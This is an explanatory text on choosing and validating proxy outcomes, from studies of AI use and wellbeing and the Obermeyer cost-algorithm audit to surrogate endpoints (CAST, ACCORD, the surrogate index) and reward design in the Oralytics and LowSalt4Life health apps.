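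A randomised comparison doesn't remove this problem if people drop out at different rates. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Two weeks after the experiment ended, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group answered a follow-up survey. The two-week group was still less lonely, but part of that gap could reflect who replied, and the survey answers alone can't rule that out. Researchers can check whether the people who didn't reply differed from the others at the start, try hard to reach a random sample of them, and calculate how lonely they would have to be to overturn the result.

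Sometimes people keep answering but begin to use the scale differently, which psychologists call *response shift*. Martin might rate his fitness at 7 out of 10 in January, join a walking group full of retired fell runners, and rate it at 5 in June because his standard has changed, even though he can now walk twice as far. Researchers sometimes ask people at the end to rate their earlier selves again by their present standards, but memories of January are unreliable by June. Giving Martin a walking test alongside each rating would at least show that his rating fell while his fitness improved.

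Measurement can also change behaviour. People who see a step count on their wrist may walk more even without a coach. Giving trackers to both groups keeps the comparison fair, but the trial then measures what the coach adds to a tracker rather than to usual care. Using trackers that hide the count would bring the comparison closer to usual care.

Self-reports of technology use deserve particular caution. In the follow-up by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported using it 0.43 standard deviations less than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in recorded use was too small to distinguish from zero. The two-week group may have wanted to believe they had changed, although the records covered fewer people and only one assistant.

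### Cost in place of illness

Administrative records avoid most of these problems, since nobody has to remember anything or fill in a form. But they record what institutions do, which may depend on who the patient is. The best-known example is a 2019 audit by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the audit included 49,618 primary care patients at one academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black, and that by industry estimates tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

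The programme was meant for people with complex medical needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sicker patients generally cost more, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores, and the programme selected too few of them. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

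A routine accuracy check would not have caught this. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out, the predictions of cost were equally good for Black and White patients. The error was the choice to predict cost, and the auditors could see it only by comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness, the number of active chronic conditions.

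Working with the manufacturer, Obermeyer and colleagues tried changing the algorithm's target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as White patients by 84%. They cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes.

Later research has developed a more general method from the episode. The 2025 work on racial bias in health data tested AEquity, a tool that helps developers compare possible targets before they build anything. Its creators used a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examined which facts about a patient the algorithm should use. If the target is a biased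 proxy, an extra fact can improve the prediction of the proxy while making the prediction of real need worse, although developers usually assume that more information can only help. For instance, where a patient lives might strongly predict future bills because it affects access to a clinic, but only weakly predict how ill the patient is.

### Measuring the well-being of Claude users

Companies that make AI assistants have detailed records of use but usually know little about how their users' lives are going. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) tried to connect the two by surveying 2,192 users of Claude, the company's assistant, in March and 624 of them again in September, and combining their answers with interviews and usage logs. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary, lists the four measures of well-being: life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge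 and relationships. The capability questions covered, for example, whether people were building new skills and could take on bigger challenges than a year earlier.

Time spent on Claude, days of use and number of conversations had almost no relationship with people's scores for self-knowledge, relationships, capability or life satisfaction. A fifth score, "intentionality", reflected whether people used AI by deliberate choice and felt in control of how much they used it. Its correlation was 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Anthropic concluded that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to well-being than how much they used Claude.

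That comparison is uneven because the amount of use came from logs, while intentionality and well-being came from the same people answering the same survey. Someone who tends to give high ratings will score well on both, and someone who feels in control of life generally may also feel in control of AI. When Anthropic adjusted for the tendency to give high ratings, the links with self-knowledge and relationships held up fairly well, but those with capability and life satisfaction weakened. The logs provided some independent support, since people who felt more capable used Claude more for work and handed it whole tasks more often.

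Anthropic wrote its own questions, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) reports a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.60 to 0.69. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), said using validated measures would have been fairly easy. Still, noise of this size would shrink a correlation with logged use by only about a fifth, so it probably isn't hiding a strong relationship. A more serious limitation is that everyone in the sample used Claude, so the study can't compare them with similar people who don't. Claude's logs also miss their use of other assistants.

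The correlations also don't show that deliberate use improves anyone's life. People who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and lonely people may open a chatbot out of habit because they have no friend to ask. Age could also contribute, because older users scored higher on both intentionality and well-being. Higher income might explain why heavier users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with life. Teaching a lonely 20-year-old to use Claude more deliberately might therefore do little for their well-being.

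Following people over time helps only a little. Average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 between March and September, and by 0.27 points among users aged 18 to 24. The other three measures showed no significant change. Only 28% of the original group answered the second survey, and many young people start a course or a job in September and meet tasks they can't yet do. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline.

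The capability score may also miss lost skills. People who said that one of their skills had deteriorated did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that some users now count what they can do with AI as part of their own capability. If so, a programmer could forget how to write code by hand and keep the same score. The researchers could have checked this by testing people's skills directly, but they didn't.

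The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence about cause because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and people in that group reported more in-person contact with others, even though most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The size of the effect did not depend on how much time people had spent on AI each day, which fits Anthropic's finding that little can be learned from minutes of use. Emotional state and broader psychological well-being showed no significant change over the two weeks, so measuring only those would have missed the effect on loneliness.

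## Choosing a short-term proxy and testing it

The walking app's algorithm could learn from a quick measurement, such as daily steps, while its developers wait for blood pressure results. The developers need to know whether blood pressure falls when *the app* gets people to walk more, and they can't determine this just from the fact that people who walk more tend to have lower blood pressure.

### How a correlated proxy misleads

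In the simplest case, the app affects blood pressure only by changing how many steps people take. Any effect of the app on blood pressure would then show up first in the step count.

Steps and blood pressure may also share a cause. Health-conscious people walk more, eat less salt and remember their tablets. Suppose people who walk an extra 1,000 steps a day have blood pressure 2 mmHg lower on average, but the walking accounts for only 0.5 mmHg of that. An app that gets people to walk 1,000 more steps a day will then lower their blood pressure by only a quarter of the amount predicted from the correlation, because it hasn't changed what they eat or whether they take their tablets.

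The app could also affect blood pressure in ways that don't depend on step count. For example, frequent reminders might make users anxious, and anxiety might raise their blood pressure.

Even without a common cause or a bypass, averages can mislead when the app affects people differently. Suppose 80% of users are fairly fit and walk 8,000 steps a day. The app raises this to 9,000, which lowers their blood pressure by 0.2 mmHg. The other 20% walk 3,000 steps, find the targets discouraging and drop to 1,000, which raises their blood pressure by 3 mmHg. Average steps and average blood pressure both rise, by 400 steps and about 0.4 mmHg, even though walking more lowers blood pressure for every user.

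### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate paradox

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, a researcher should be able to conclude that it has no effect on the outcome either, and the reverse. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out the four criteria that put this into practice:

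1. The treatment affects the outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome. In symbols, $P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S)$, where $Y$ is the outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $W$ the treatment.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding. To check it, the developers would run a trial that measures both steps and blood pressure, and compare people who walk 7,000 steps a day with the app to people who walk 7,000 without it. If the app users have higher blood pressure, the app may be affecting blood pressure in a way that step counts don't capture.

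A common cause can produce the same gap, even if the app works entirely through walking. Someone who walks 7,000 steps unprompted is probably more health-conscious than someone who needed the app to do it, and so probably eats less salt. A proxy can therefore carry the whole effect of a treatment and still fail as a surrogate, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, passing the test doesn't prove a causal link either. A proxy could pass, for example, because the effects of a bypass and a common cause cancel out.

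*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic. Few proxies capture everything a treatment does. The criteria also apply to one treatment at a time, so step count might meet them for a walking group but not for an app that sends repeated reminders.

The *surrogate paradox* is the worst way for a proxy to fail. The treatment improves the proxy, a better proxy goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The app that discouraged its least active users was an example. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

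- People with better values of the surrogate tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment improves the surrogate across its whole range, so that at least as many treated as untreated people exceed any given threshold.
- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who had the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't.

The discouraging app breaks the second condition, because the share of users walking more than 2,000 steps falls from 100% to 80%. The developers could spot that in the step data alone. An app that causes anxiety breaks the third condition. They can't check that one without measuring blood pressure in both groups, which is the work they wanted a proxy to avoid. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes the usual situation, in which an earlier study measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new study measures only the surrogate.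 Any conclusion about the outcome in the new study depends on how closely that study resembles the earlier one.

Avoiding the paradox on average doesn't protect everyone. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can worsen some people's outcomes even if it worsens nobody's surrogate and improving the surrogate harms nobody. An average improvement could easily hide harm to a few users who react badly to reminders.

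### CAST and ACCORD

Heart attack survivors who often have extra, early heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the trial that tested the drugs.

The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (CAST) enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so they already knew the drugs would improve the proxy, the number of extra beats. They gave 755 patients encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

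The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, such deaths were 3.6 times as likely with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9). The usual explanation is that damaged heart muscle produces both the extra beats and the fatal rhythms, so removing the beats left the damage in place, and that the drugs could also set off fatal rhythms of their own. The same review criticizes doctors for later applying the result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. A trial that discredits a proxy for one group of patients doesn't necessarily discredit it for others.

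ACCORD, a trial in type 2 diabetes, is harder to interpret. Its proxy was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. Earlier British data had linked the lowest risk of complications to an HbA1c below 6%, and *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control* says this finding reinforced a "the lower, the better" strategy.

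The researchers randomised 10,251 people at high risk of heart disease, at 77 sites in the US and Canada. Half, the intensive group, had a blood sugar target below 6.0%, and the rest had a target of 7.0% to 7.9%. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that both groups started at an average of 8.3% and that the intensive group got down to 6.4%. But 257 people in that group died, compared with 203 in the other, and the researchers stopped the blood sugar part of the trial early, after less than four years. The abstract of *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* gives a hazard ratio for death of 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46), meaning the risk of dying at any given time was about 22% higher in the intensive group. The ratio for the main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease, was 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04),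 so the treatment may have prevented some heart attacks and strokes even though it increased deaths.

It still isn't clear why more patients died in the intensive group. Patients in that group took more drugs, and were more likely to gain over 10 kg and to need help with dangerously low blood sugar. Yet NEJM Journal Watch reported that low blood sugar could explain few of the deaths, and that the excess risk was confined to some of the intensively treated patients. Nine years after the trial began, *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* found no difference between the groups in deaths from all causes, though cardiovascular deaths were still 20% more likely in the intensive group.

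ACCORD tested whether lowering blood sugar further, with the drugs available at the time, was better. Both groups were treated to lower it, so the trial doesn't show that blood sugar is a useless proxy. The result is concerning for systems that learn by trial and error, because a simple reward would favor getting blood sugar as low as possible.

### The surrogate index

A single proxy rarely captures everything a treatment does, so it makes sense to use several, but it is hard to know how much weight each should get. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights by how well the short-term measures predict the long-term outcome.

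Their method needs two sets of data. For the walking app, one could be a four-week trial that randomly gives the app to half the participants and records steps, sleep and stress. The other could be older health records from people who never had the app, with the same three measures and each person's blood pressure a year later. The developers use the old records to fit a formula that predicts blood pressure from the short-term measures. They then apply it to the trial participants and subtract the average prediction for those without the app from the average for those with it.

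To see why this can work, let $W$ be 1 for people with the app and 0 for the rest, $S$ the short-term measures, and $Y$ blood pressure a year later. The *surrogate index* is the prediction from the old records, $\mu(s) = E[Y \mid S = s]$. Because the trial is randomised, the true effect of the app is

$$\tau = E[Y \mid W=1] - E[Y \mid W=0].$$

Each of these averages is also an average over people with different values of $S$:

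$$E[Y \mid W=w] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid S, W=w]\;\big|\;W=w\,\big].$$

If Prentice's fourth criterion holds, the inner term doesn't depend on $w$. If the old records also describe the people in the trial correctly, the inner term equals $\mu(S)$. Substituting gives

$$\tau = E[\mu(S) \mid W=1] - E[\mu(S) \mid W=0],$$

and the developers can calculate everything on the right without waiting a year. When the formula is linear, the estimate is simply the app's effect on each short-term measure, multiplied by that measure's weight and added up. (Athey and colleagues also adjust for what people were like before the trial, which these formulas leave out.)

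The derivation uses three assumptions. Assignment to the app has to be random, or as good as random once the analysis adjusts for earlier differences. The short-term measures have to satisfy Prentice's fourth criterion, which Athey and colleagues call *surrogacy*. The relationship between those measures and the outcome has to be the same in both datasets, which they call *comparability*. Researchers can't confirm all three assumptions from the two datasets, because neither records both the treatment and the long-term outcome for any one person.

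Suppose the developers use only steps. In the old records each extra 1,000 steps a day lowers blood pressure by 0.5 mmHg, and for once the relationship is entirely causal. The app adds 1,000 steps, so the index predicts a fall of 0.5 mmHg. But the app's reminders also cause stress, which adds 1 mmHg. The true effect is

$$-0.5 + 1.0 = +0.5 \text{ mmHg},$$

so the developers would announce a benefit while their users' blood pressure went up. A larger trial would only make them more confident of the wrong answer.

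Measuring stress as well could fix this. If the app raises stress by two points on a questionnaire, and each point is associated with an extra 0.5 mmHg in the old records, the index comes out at the correct value, +0.5. But this works only if the old records include stress, and if stress from repeated phone reminders affects blood pressure in the same way as stress from debt or a bad job. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) says that in practice treatments commonly affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate.

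In their main empirical test of the method, Athey and colleagues used data from GAIN, a job training programme for Californian welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for nine years. Averaged over all 36 quarters, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's later results and tried to estimate this average effect from the early ones, using 13,725 people at three other sites as the old records. For comparison, they calculated a "naive" estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

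| Quarters of data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index almost exactly matched the true effect, while the naive estimate was nearly twice as large because the programme's early gains faded.

This result is impressive, but the test was easier than it looks. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the 36-quarter average, and because the effect was largest early, they account for about 30% of the total effect. The surrogates were also mostly earlier measurements of employment and earnings, so the method had to predict how a job record would continue, which is easier than predicting blood pressure from step counts.

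Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions here because they had the hidden data. Surrogacy looked reasonable by the sixth quarter, when the programme made a difference of only 0.4 points among people with similar early records, down from 5.2 points after one quarter. Comparability failed because there was a small but statistically significant difference between Riverside and the other sites. Without assuming comparability, the researchers could only place the effect between −7.6 and +19.4 points. They suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, which seems a better reason to trust an index than one success.

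### Learning from past experiments

Unlike most health researchers, large technology companies have already run thousands of randomised experiments. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly shows users one of two versions of a product. Analysts can use an archive of these tests to check whether the changes that raised a proxy also raised the long-term outcome. This is much more useful to a designer than knowing whether users who score high on the proxy also do well on the outcome.

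*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with measured effects after 63 days at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But of the changes that the 63-day results supported launching, the 14-day predictions supported only 79% in one comparison and 65% in another. Overall agreement was probably high because many tests show no clear effect at either date.

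The best proxy also depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *measured* effect in a new test and the *true* effect on the long-term outcome:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + N/V}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the outcome, $V$ is how much the true effects on the proxy vary from test to test, and $N$ is the variance of the noise, which shrinks as the test gets bigger.

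Suppose the walking app's developers are choosing between app openings, with $r = 0.5$, and minutes of exercise, with $r = 0.9$. In a small test, the noise ratio $N/V$ might be 0.56 for openings and 8 for exercise, which gives openings a quality of 0.40 and exercise 0.30. In a test 100 times as large, the quality is 0.87 for exercise and 0.50 for openings. A team that only runs small tests could therefore have a sound statistical reason to keep using openings, the worse guide to health, though running fewer and larger tests would often be better. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for cases where the company can also observe the real outcome, and recommends giving the outcome more weight as the test grows.

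Tripuraneni and colleagues used 307 past tests of a Google recommendation system to learn how to combine three proxies. On tests not used for the fitting, the combination scored 0.30 for quality, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. Even the combination tracked the true long-term effect only loosely.

Archives of past tests can also make a proxy seem related to the outcome when it isn't. By chance, one arm of a test may contain slightly more keen users. Keen users watch more and keep their subscriptions longer, so both the proxy and the outcome will look better in that arm even if the change did nothing. Adding more tests of the same size doesn't remove this error. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) deal with it by randomly splitting each test's users, then using one part to choose the winning version and the other to measure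 its gain. When they applied this method to 123 Netflix tests, a launch rule based on a new proxy raised the estimated gain in the company's main long-term metric by about 33%. The evidence was borderline (P values between 0.07 and 0.09), but Netflix adopted the rule because doing so risked little and might gain a lot.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of industry practice, based on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants broadly agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. The exceptions include changes to content quality and relevance, which makes short-term results a less reliable guide for designing notifications. When Facebook cut its notifications down to the relevant ones, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. The participants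 also agreed that there is little public evidence on how often effects reverse, and that companies usually stop tests early when the results look bad, so their archives contain little about the long-term effects of harmful changes.

They were also sceptical of elaborate indices. An early reading of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on. For the walking app, that would be a home blood pressure reading after four weeks, which would reflect the effects of both the extra steps and the stress. Participants generally preferred to learn from experiments when they had enough of them, because statistical adjustment often fails to remove the effects of common causes. In a 21-month test of advertising at the music service Pandora, several methods based on ordinary user data gave biased estimates, and some got the sign wrong.

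A proxy that has worked for one type of change may fail for another. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity at day 7 and activity at day 60, then starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity at day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity at day 60 as it did before.

In nearly all of this work, the long-term outcome is retention, revenue or something similar. A proxy that predicts retention and revenue perfectly might be unrelated to whether users are better off. The statistical methods would work as well for blood pressure, but few developers of health apps have even ten trials that measured it. Fitting an index from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, so a developer with three trials would do better to test one or two proxies carefully.

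### An ordered test for a proxy

The developers can put a candidate through these checks in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. **List the ways the system could raise the proxy without helping anyone.** If one of them is easy and no guardrail would block it, reject the proxy. App openings fail here, because an alarming message raises them immediately.
2. **Look for randomised trials in which treatments changed the proxy, and check whether the outcome changed too.** A correlation between people isn't enough. If there are no such trials, restrict the proxy to small decisions, such as which of two friendly messages to send, until there is one.
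3. **In a trial that measures both, compare people in the two arms who have the same value of the proxy.** If their outcomes differ, look for the missing path, measure it and repeat the comparison. Reject the proxy if the remaining gap could turn a benefit into a harm, as 1 mmHg of stress did to 0.5 mmHg of walking.
4. **Repeat the comparison for each group named in the outcome statement.** If steps go up but blood pressure gets worse among people living alone, don't use steps to choose their messages.
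5. **Compare the planned use with the trials behind the proxy.** Restrict the proxy to the same kind of treatment, similar people and the range of values that the trials covered. Evidence about going from 3,000 steps to 8,000 says little about going to 20,000.
6. **Accept the proxy for that use, and keep checking it.** Leave a randomly chosen group without the app, measure everyone's blood pressure on a fixed schedule, and stop using the proxy if the predicted and measured effects drift apart.

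## Turning the outcome into a reward function

A proxy that passes these checks must still be turned into a reward, because a learning algorithm needs a number after every decision. The number that works best for training may differ from the one the designers care about. Oralytics, a system that encourages people to brush their teeth, keeps the two numbers separate, and its designers have published both and explained why.

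### Brushing quality in Oralytics

Oralytics consists of a phone app and an electric toothbrush with sensors. Before each of a person's usual morning and evening brushing times, an algorithm decides whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or a motivational message. Like HeartSteps, an earlier system for encouraging walking, Oralytics uses a form of *contextual bandit*, a learning algorithm that picks an action based on the current situation and learns from the immediate reward alone. In Oralytics, the situation is the time of day, how well the person has brushed recently, how many recent prompts they have had, and whether they opened the app the day before.

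The long-term result the team wants, or *distal outcome*, is healthy teeth and gums, which would take years to measure. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, therefore work with a *proximal outcome*, a short-term result that a prompt should produce at once. They use the quality of the next brushing session,

$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180),$$

where $B$ is the number of seconds the person brushes and $P$ is the number of seconds they press too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 15 of them scores 115. A missed session scores 0.

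Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds. The score is capped at 180, so the algorithm gains nothing by getting people to brush for ten minutes. Because the cap applies after the subtraction, extra brushing can offset the penalty for pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for four minutes and presses too hard for one of them scores 180, the same as someone who brushes gently for three.

The formula also doesn't account for where people brush, so someone who carefully brushed only their front teeth for three minutes would get the maximum score. The team considered including how evenly people brush the different parts of the mouth, but in a pilot the toothbrush recorded this in only about 82% of sessions, because it needed a Bluetooth connection and the person had to stand close to the docking station.

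### The cost of a prompt

The algorithm doesn't learn from $Q$. It learns from

$$R = Q - C,$$

where $C$ is a cost that applies only when the algorithm sends a prompt. Trella and colleagues call $R$ the "surrogate reward", but "training reward" is clearer here, since nobody is proposing it as a surrogate in the medical sense. With the weights the team finally chose, the cost of a prompt is

$$C = 80 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\bar B > 111 \text{ and } \bar A > 0.5] \;+\; 40 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\bar A > 0.8].$$

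Each $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. $\bar B$ is the person's average brushing quality over the last 14 sessions, and $\bar A$ is the share of the last 14 decisions on which the algorithm sent a prompt. Both averages weight recent values more heavily, from about 11% for the latest to about 4% for the oldest.

The 80-second penalty applies to people who already brush well and have had prompts more than about half the time. The 111-second threshold for brushing well was the median brushing time in an earlier study of 32 people. The 40-second penalty applies to anyone who has had prompts more than about 80% of the time, however well they brush. Good brushers have a lower threshold for prompts because the team believes people who don't need reminders get annoyed by them sooner.

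Suppose Joan has averaged 125 lately and Pete has averaged 40. Tonight Joan brushes for 150 seconds and presses too hard for 10, and Pete brushes for 70 seconds and presses too hard for 5.

| | Brushing quality $Q$ | Reward without a prompt | Reward with a prompt, if $\bar A = 0.6$ | Reward with a prompt, if $\bar A = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 140 | 140 | 140 − 80 = 60 | 140 − 80 − 40 = 20 |
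| Pete | 65 | 65 | 65 − 0 = 65 | 65 − 40 = 25 |

At $\bar A = 0.6$, a prompt is worth sending to Joan only if it raises her expected brushing quality by more than 80 seconds. She averages 125 seconds and the cap is 180, so a prompt could hardly add more than 55. The penalty therefore almost rules out sending her prompts while it applies. Pete's penalty at $\bar A = 0.9$ is 40 seconds, which an unusually effective prompt could outweigh.

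In practice Joan would still get some prompts, because the team keeps the probability of sending one between 20% and 80% in every situation. This lets them later compare sessions with and without prompts. The algorithm also predicts rewards with a linear model, which can only approximate sharp thresholds like these.

### Delayed effects

*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) judges each version of the algorithm by total brushing quality and leaves out the cost, $C$, because the goal is for people to brush well and a low $C$ does not itself improve their teeth. The training reward includes the cost because contextual bandits ignore *delayed effects*. For example, a prompt may improve this morning's brushing but make the person slightly more likely to ignore tomorrow's prompt.

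An algorithm that plans ahead would take this into account. Let $V(s)$ be the total future brushing quality to expect from someone in situation $s$, if the algorithm makes the best decisions from then on. The best rule is to send a prompt only if

$$E[Q \mid s, \text{prompt}] - E[Q \mid s, \text{no prompt}] > \eta(s),$$

$$\eta(s) = \gamma\,\big(E[V(s') \mid s, \text{no prompt}] - E[V(s') \mid s, \text{prompt}]\big).$$

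$s'$ is the person's next situation, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. The left side of the rule is what the prompt adds now, and $\eta(s)$ is what it takes away later. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds tonight but makes each of the next 20 prompts one second less effective. With $\gamma$ close to 1, $\eta$ is about 20, so the prompt does more harm than good. A contextual bandit would still send it because it treats $\eta$ as zero.

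If the bandit learns from $Q - C$ instead, its rule becomes

$$E[Q \mid s, \text{prompt}] - E[Q \mid s, \text{no prompt}] > C(s),$$

so $C$ takes the place of $\eta$. Trella and colleagues call it a "crude proxy" for the delayed effect.

An algorithm that learns $\eta$ from data would have had to estimate how each prompt changes a person's later behaviour from only 140 decisions per person over 70 days. The data are also very noisy, with participants in one earlier study skipping 53% of sessions and brushing quality having a mean of 63 seconds and a standard deviation of 75. Repairing a complicated algorithm halfway through the clinical trial would also have undermined the trial. A fixed cost will be somewhat wrong for most people, but it gives the algorithm nothing extra to learn.

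$C$ is never negative, so the training reward leaves out any later benefit of prompts. If three weeks of prompts leave Pete with a habit of brushing before bed, the reward for those prompts doesn't count his brushing on the evenings that follow.

### How the team chose 80 and 40

The team had little data on how people react to too many prompts, so they chose the weights by simulation. They modelled the brushing of people in an earlier study, none of whom had received prompts, and made assumptions about how prompts would affect them. After a simulated person had too many prompts, later prompts kept only 80%, 50% or none of their effect until a week with fewer prompts restored it.

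The researchers then tried weights from 0 to 180 and compared the total brushing quality each produced for the average person and for the person at the 25th percentile. The second measure is a simple check that a better average doesn't leave the worst brushers worse off. In the 2022 simulations, leaving out the cost term performed worst in every case, and the team provisionally set both weights to 100.

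This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated people tired of prompts under the same conditions, and at the same thresholds, that trigger the penalty. It shows that the penalty helps if people tire of prompts the way the team expects.

A pilot study then gave some evidence that the penalty was unnecessary, because people who had recently had more prompts brushed for longer. But the pilot had only nine participants, and it also suggested that a prompt makes the next session worse, which the team considered nonsensical. They compromised by reducing the weights to 80 and 40, which still did well in new simulations. Average brushing quality in those simulations varied by only a few seconds per session across all the weights they tried, so the exact values probably don't matter much.

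The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 of the 79 participants, because an engineering fault had lost the others' data. The algorithm learned that prompts help in the evening for poor brushers who have had few prompts and didn't open the app the day before. It also learned not to send prompts in the morning to people who already brush nearly as well as they should, have had several prompts and did open the app. To check whether these patterns were due to chance, the paper simulated the trial 500 times for each situation, with prompts having no effect in that situation. The real results for both patterns stood out from the simulations, but those for a third pattern that had looked convincing did not.

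The algorithm can learn when prompts help even if the overall system doesn't improve anyone's brushing much. A second trial compares people who get the coaching with people who get standard instruction and feedback. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 230 planned participants and a completion date of September 2027. According to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, the main result will be how often and how long people brush over 19 weeks, so even this trial will mainly test the proximal outcome.

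### LowSalt4Life 2

Oralytics can use a reward close to its intended outcome because a toothbrush can measure brushing, but no sensor can detect whether someone has ordered the less salty dish. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm for an app-based mHealth intervention* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in LowSalt4Life 2, the larger successor to the diet app trial. The goal is still to lower sodium intake, but an algorithm now decides whether to send a notification each time someone arrives at a grocery store or restaurant. The algorithm receives a reward of 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise.

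The team would have preferred to reward low-sodium choices but had no practical way to observe them. Asking people what they had just chosen would have been a burden, many wouldn't have answered, and the answers might have been inaccurate. Laboratory tests of sodium couldn't provide a result for each shopping trip. App openings can be recorded without burdening users, and they are plausibly linked to the goal because people can use the app to look up less salty options at that restaurant or store. The 30-minute window gives people time to do this and excludes most openings unrelated to the visit.

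The earlier objection that alarming messages can increase app openings is weaker here because the algorithm decides only whether to send a notification, not its wording. But the algorithm can still learn to favour people who glance at the app and still order the fries.

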